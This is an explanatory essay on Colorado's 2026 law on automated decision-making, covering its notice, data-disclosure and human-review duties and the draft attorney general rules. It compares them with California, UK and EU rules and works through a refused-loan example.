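Colorado's 2024 act was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It required companies that built or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care. The act that replaced it drops that duty, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*. None of these requirements ever took effect. According to the Colorado General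 Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026 and passed it 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

The law firm Kelley Drye's *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) calls the new approach a "disclosure-and-rights model". It leaves more of the work to the people affected. For example, an impact assessment might have shown before launch that a lender's software wrongly refuses one group more often than another, which no single applicant can see from her own refusal. Discrimination is still illegal in Colorado, but someone now has to suspect it before it can be challenged. The state could have kept both impact assessments and the right to contest.

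The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies if an automated system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the decision maker must describe the decision and the system's role in it, and explain how the person can correct her data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must also:

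- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not "default to the system output";
- have enough information to understand the system's intended use, limitations, types of input and principal factors.

A clerk who feeds the same file into the same formula would fail this test. The third requirement is the hardest to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the software 95% of the time may be deferring to it or may find that it is usually right. Planting cases with known software errors in the reviewer's caseload would help tell the two apart.

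The act leaves much of the detail to the state's attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) published draft rules in August and a revised draft in October. Most of the detail below comes from the August draft, and the final rules may differ from it.

### Ten parts and what they cost

| Part | What it prevents | Main cost | Does Colorado have it? |
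|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | People never learn that software was involved | Letters and public notices | Yes |
| Disclosure of the data used | Errors stay hidden from the person who would recognise them | Tracing data to its source | Yes, with more detail in the draft rules |
| A simple way to file | People give up before they start | More challenges to review | In the draft rules |
| Suspension during review | Harm occurs before the reviewer decides | Continued payments to people who turn out not to qualify | In the draft rules, "where possible" |
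| Proof by the decision maker | People lose because someone else holds the evidence | Some false denials succeed | In the draft rules, for some data |
| An independent reviewer | The original decision maker defends its own mistake | Trained staff | In the draft rules, "whenever feasible" |
| Deadlines | People win too late | Extra staff at busy times | In the draft rules |
| Remedy | A finding of error changes nothing | Reversals and compensation | Reconsideration, but no compensation |
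| System-wide correction | Others keep suffering from the same fault | Searching old files | No clear duty |
| Records | Nobody can tell whether a review was genuine | Time to write up each case | Yes, with more detail in the draft rules |

For the loan applicant, disclosure of the data matters most. If she asked, the bank would have to send her all the personal data the system used about her, including her score, and name the sources. If a data broker supplied an item, the bank would have to name the broker and where the broker got it. She would learn almost nothing from the words "credit history", but she could see what was wrong and whom to call if the entry showed one missed payment, the lender that reported it and the agency that passed it on.

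The refusal notice would have to link directly to a page where she could start a challenge at any time of day. The bank couldn't make her open a new account or pay to prove her identity, and it would have to let her say what she disputes and supply evidence. An easier procedure will bring in more challenges, both weak and strong, so the bank needs to budget for reviewers when it designs the form.

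Suspension would do little for her, since she never had the loan. It matters more to a tenant whose landlord won't renew her lease or a customer whose bank is about to send her debt to collectors. The cost depends on how long the review takes. In the earlier benefits example, holding hearings on request left the agency enough money to keep paying people it had rightly cut off while they waited, up to about €400 each. If the benefit is €600 a month, €400 covers 20 days. A review that took the draft's full 45 days would cost €900 per person, so an agency that wants to suspend its cuts has a strong reason to decide quickly.

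The rule about proof could help the applicant a great deal. If the bank got the disputed data from someone else and has "no documentation" to support it, her word that the data is wrong is enough. But the bank may argue that the entry in the credit database is its documentation. If that counts, the rule won't help her, because the entry is what she disputes. The final rules could prevent this by requiring evidence that the record belongs to her, such as a matching date of birth or account number.

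The reviewer would have to be someone who did not make the original decision and does not report to the person who did, if feasible. Managers could not steer her decision, and the company would have to protect her from retaliation. The review could not use automated decision-making technology. That ban guards against automation bias, but it also rules out some useful software, such as tools that find other files with the same fault. A narrower ban on software that recommends an answer would still allow such tools.

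A company would have 10 days to confirm that it had received a request and 45 days to complete the review. These deadlines would quickly expose a bank with too few staff. The 17 reviewers at the bank in the earlier example could finish 204 appeals a day, or roughly 6,500 in 45 days (about 32 working days). If 2,000 appeals arrived each day, the queue would pass 6,500 on the fourth day, and people who appealed after that would wait more than 45 days.

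If the review succeeds because the data was corrected, the bank must decide again using the new data and tell the applicant the result. Neither the act nor the draft gives her compensation for a more expensive loan she took out in the meantime. The draft also lets a reviewer have a faulty system corrected and the decision made again, but it sets no clear duty to reopen other people's cases. This omission is the most serious, as Robodebt showed when a tribunal kept cancelling debts one at a time. Abiri recommends remedies that repair both outcomes and rules, and public logs of rule changes. With such a log, someone the bank refused in March could see that the bank had corrected its matching software in May and ask for a new decision.

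The draft would also require companies to record who reviewed each case, when, what evidence the reviewer had and why she decided as she did. Timestamps would show if a review took only three minutes. If each write-up takes five minutes, 200 appeals a day would add about 17 hours of daily work, enough to require three more reviewers. That seems worthwhile, because without the record an inspector would have only the company's word that anyone had reviewed the case.

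### When a company may refuse to review

The right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The draft lists seven factors for deciding this, including how much harm the decision did, whether it is reversible, what the review would cost and how large the company is. They resemble the *Mathews* test, which weighs the harm and the value of a safeguard against its cost. Here, though, the company that would pay for the review does the weighing first, rather than a court as in *Mathews*.

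The draft limits this power. The company must prove, with specific evidence, that a review would be unreasonable. If a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the rules presume that a review is reasonable. The draft gives housing as an example of a basic need. A personal loan might not qualify. If it doesn't, the applicant could not rely on the presumption, and a small lender would have a better excuse than a large one for refusing to review the same mistake.

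A review can also miss errors in the underlying evidence, as an example in the draft shows. A shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer finds that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, so the reviewer need not examine that evidence. If the score was low because of somebody else's missed payment, the customer would lose. To get a better review, she would have to find the error first and report it in her request.

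If a company ignores its duties, the affected person can't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, but one person working two days a week can't follow up many ignored requests.

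Private lawsuits are expensive, and they might lead companies to settle weak claims or avoid useful tools. Those are reasonable objections, but Colorado had options besides leaving enforcement to the attorney general. It could have let people take an unanswered request to an ombudsman or an independent settlement body, as European social media users can, and made the result binding.

### What businesses and consumer groups object to

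Businesses object first to the breadth of the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued in July that the act should not apply when a person with real authority exercises independent judgement, even if she often agrees with the software. The October draft presumes that an output influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision maker reviewed it, and it matched the result. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful loan officer will agree with an accurate tool most of the time, even if it does not influence her decisions.

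The applicant has no way to find out whether the officer would have made the same decision without the tool, but the bank does. The October draft lets a company rebut the presumption by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. This puts the burden on the company, which has the evidence.

Crenshaw also says that naming every source of data is infeasible, and asks for categories such as "consumer reporting agencies" instead. Naming every source is probably difficult for a company that buys data through several vendors. But if the company can't say where a fact came from, it can hardly check whether the fact is true, and the applicant can't either. He also proposes withholding scores because people could use them to reverse-engineer a model. This is easier to accept for complex models, as long as applicants still see the inputs. The October draft also gives a company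 15 days to list everyone else who holds relevant data, and he wants 45.

Crenshaw also asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the compliance deadline, and points out that the state has not published figures on what compliance would cost. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw answers that this promise is not binding. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology and banking groups.

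Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay jointly welcomed the proposals in general but warned that many would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that people need to be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong, not just be invited to appeal. The store-card example supports this argument.

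The act has large exemptions, which neither side's comments would change. It mostly exempts health insurers and hospitals covered by federal health-privacy law, and it treats other insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's own insurance rules on algorithms. It excludes content moderation and fraud-prevention technology, and it covers work only where an employment relationship exists or may arise. The act would therefore do little or nothing for patients refused treatment by a Medicare insurer, people who lose a social media account, and many drivers suspended by a ride-hailing app.

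### How other laws compare

California's new regulations on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only to businesses above certain sizes, and only if a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A covered business must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the result, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

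Opting out would not necessarily help the loan applicant, because a loan officer who reads her file will see the same missed payment. She needs the right to correct that entry. California's general privacy law includes that right, but these regulations do not mention it.

Other governments have used some of the same elements in very different instruments. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened restrictions on automated decisions but kept safeguards for the people affected. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is an international treaty. In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-24-10 required federal agencies to provide notice, human consideration and remedies when AI affected people's rights, as Abiri describes. A 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, replaced it and kept a form of appeal.

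| Law | Which decisions it covers | What the affected person gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's act (from January 2027) | Decisions in seven fields that software materially influences | A description of the decision, correction of data and human review | Review only if commercially reasonable, and no right to sue |
| California's regulations (from January 2027) | Significant decisions by larger businesses without human involvement | Information, and either an opt-out or a human appeal | Don't apply if a qualified person analyses the output |
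| UK act (rules in force since February 2026) | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest | Doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most listed high-risk systems | An explanation | No right to contest |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies' high-impact uses of AI | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Agency officials can waive the requirement |
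| Canada's directive | Federal departments' automated administrative decisions | Notice, an explanation and information on how to challenge the decision | Doesn't cover private companies |
| Council of Europe convention | Uses of AI that significantly affect human rights | Enough information to contest a decision, and a way to complain to an authority | Depends on states ratifying it and passing their own laws |

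In California and the UK, a bank can avoid the special rules for automated decisions by having a loan officer genuinely consider each case. Applicants may benefit if she catches mistakes, but when she misses one, the applicant loses the rights that come with a fully automated decision. Colorado's test avoids this problem because it depends on whether the software influenced the decision, which can happen even when a person makes the final decision.

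The GDPR's right to contest, in Article 22(3), has the same limit as the UK rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting other parts of Article 22 to make fully automated decisions easier to justify. Under the proposal, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal would keep the right to contest, so its main effect would be that more people might need it.

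### Whether Article 86 has any effect yet

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must also be based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the act's list of sensitive uses such as credit scoring and hiring.

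Article 86 of the EU's AI Act had a start date of 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU amended the act through the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86 because it is in a different chapter.

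On a strict reading, people have had the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act since August, but they can't use it because no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the Annex III list, which already includes credit scoring. The strict reading seems stronger because the list alone doesn't settle which systems are high-risk. The postponed rules exempt some listed systems, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, so a court would have to apply rules that are not yet in force to decide who has the right. Article 86 therefore probably has no practical effect before December 2027.

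The delay matters less for fully automated decisions, because the GDPR already entitles people to an explanation, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right. It matters more to a loan applicant when a loan officer makes the final decision with help from a score. Even in 2028, Article 86 will entitle her to an explanation, but she will need some other law to contest the decision.

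### Research on contestable systems

Researchers have tried to build contestability into systems instead of adding an appeals form afterwards. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) combines earlier proposals into a framework that includes explanations, requests for human review, built-in safeguards, ways for people to influence a decision as the system makes it, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It also covers organisational practices, such as testing after launch and third-party oversight. For the bank, this would mean monitoring disputes about missed payments and investigating any sudden rise, as well as answering each letter.

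Henin and Le Métayer focus on the argument between the two sides in *Beyond Explainability* (2021). They distinguish an explanation, which helps someone understand how a system reached a result, from a justification, which shows that the result is right according to some outside norm. A challenge should likewise appeal to a norm. "The missed payment lowered your score by 15 points" explains the refusal. To justify it, the bank would have to show that it may count missed payments and that this one was the applicant's. She could accept the explanation and still win if the bank couldn't show that the missed payment was hers.

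*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* offers a way to measure such designs. Its Contestability Assessment Scale gives a system points for eight properties, divides each by the maximum available, and adds them up with these weights:

| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 |
| Traceability | 0.12 |
| Safeguards against retaliation or harm | 0.12 |
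| Adaptivity, or whether challenges lead to changes | 0.10 |
| Auditing | 0.10 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.07 |

The paper applies the scale to an imagined hospital system that looks for disease in chest X-rays. The system explains its predictions with heatmaps that patients find hard to read, and only clinicians can challenge the predictions. It scores 0.551 out of 1. The changes the paper considers easiest, such as creating a formal appeal process and learning from feedback, would raise the score to 0.622. Harder ones, such as outside audits and wider access to records, would raise it to 0.927. About half of the difference between 0.622 and 0.927 comes from explainability, because the harder changes also include a model that people can understand directly.

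The weights are difficult to defend as a measure of contestability. Replacing after-the-fact explanations with a readable model adds 0.15, while letting everyone challenge decisions when nobody could before adds only 0.12. A system that nobody could contest might still get full marks for explainability, traceability, auditing and quality of explanations, for a score of 0.59. The X-ray system scores lower, even though it lets clinicians object. The scale also leaves out how many challenges succeed, although the paper's more general formula includes a success rate.

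Its authors acknowledge that the scores rely on subjective judgements, and they let users change the weights as long as explainability keeps the highest one. Medicare's appeal figures suggest a different order. Most wrongly refused patients never appealed, so ease of contestation, which includes help with filing and fee waivers, probably deserves a weight much higher than 0.07. A bank could use the eight properties as a checklist and report separately how many wrong decisions it found and reversed.

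### The refused loan from start to finish

Suppose the bank adopts all ten parts. It refuses the applicant with a score of 15 and sends her a letter that day, with a copy of the data it used. She sees a missed payment to a lender she has never dealt with. She clicks the link, writes "this account isn't mine" and attaches a statement of her own accounts.

The bank now has to prove that the record is the applicant's. A reviewer who took no part in the refusal asks the lender for the borrower's date of birth, and it doesn't match the applicant's. The reviewer removes the missed payment and runs the formula again, which gives 60 − 30 = 30. The bank approves the loan, pays any extra borrowing costs the delay caused and tells the credit agency to correct its file.

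The reviewer also records that the bank's software matched the payment to the applicant by name alone. The bank searches for other files matched in the same way and finds 50 files. Correcting a file with one false missed payment adds 15 points, so the bank can approve any of those people who scored at least 5 but less than 20. It writes to them without waiting for a complaint. It also corrects the files of the others, who may need accurate files when they apply to another lender.

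Under Colorado's draft rules, the same case could take much longer. The bank could take 30 days to send the notice, 45 to answer her request for data and 45 more to finish the review, for a total of 120 days. By then, someone else may have bought the house. Sending the data with the refusal would save up to 45 days and take the bank little extra work, since its system had to read the data to make the decision.

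She could get this far without knowing how the bank weighs income or debt, but an explanation would still help her. If she knew that the missed payment had lowered her score by 15 points and that she was 5 points short of approval, she could see that correcting it would change the result. The reviewer needs to understand the formula for the same reason. And if every fact in the file were right, the applicant might still object to how the bank used one of them, such as her postcode, but she could do so only if she knew the bank had counted it.

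Colorado's draft rules would require companies to accurately give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, even if they offer human review. Some opaque models might therefore become unusable for these decisions, even though the state's law otherwise relies heavily on people's ability to challenge the result.

Explanations also help people who get their file corrected but are still refused the loan. With an income of €20,000, as in the earlier variant, the applicant would still score only 10 after the correction. She would then need to earn €5,000 more or repay about €3,330 of her debt. That advice would be worth following because the bank would have calculated it from the corrected file.
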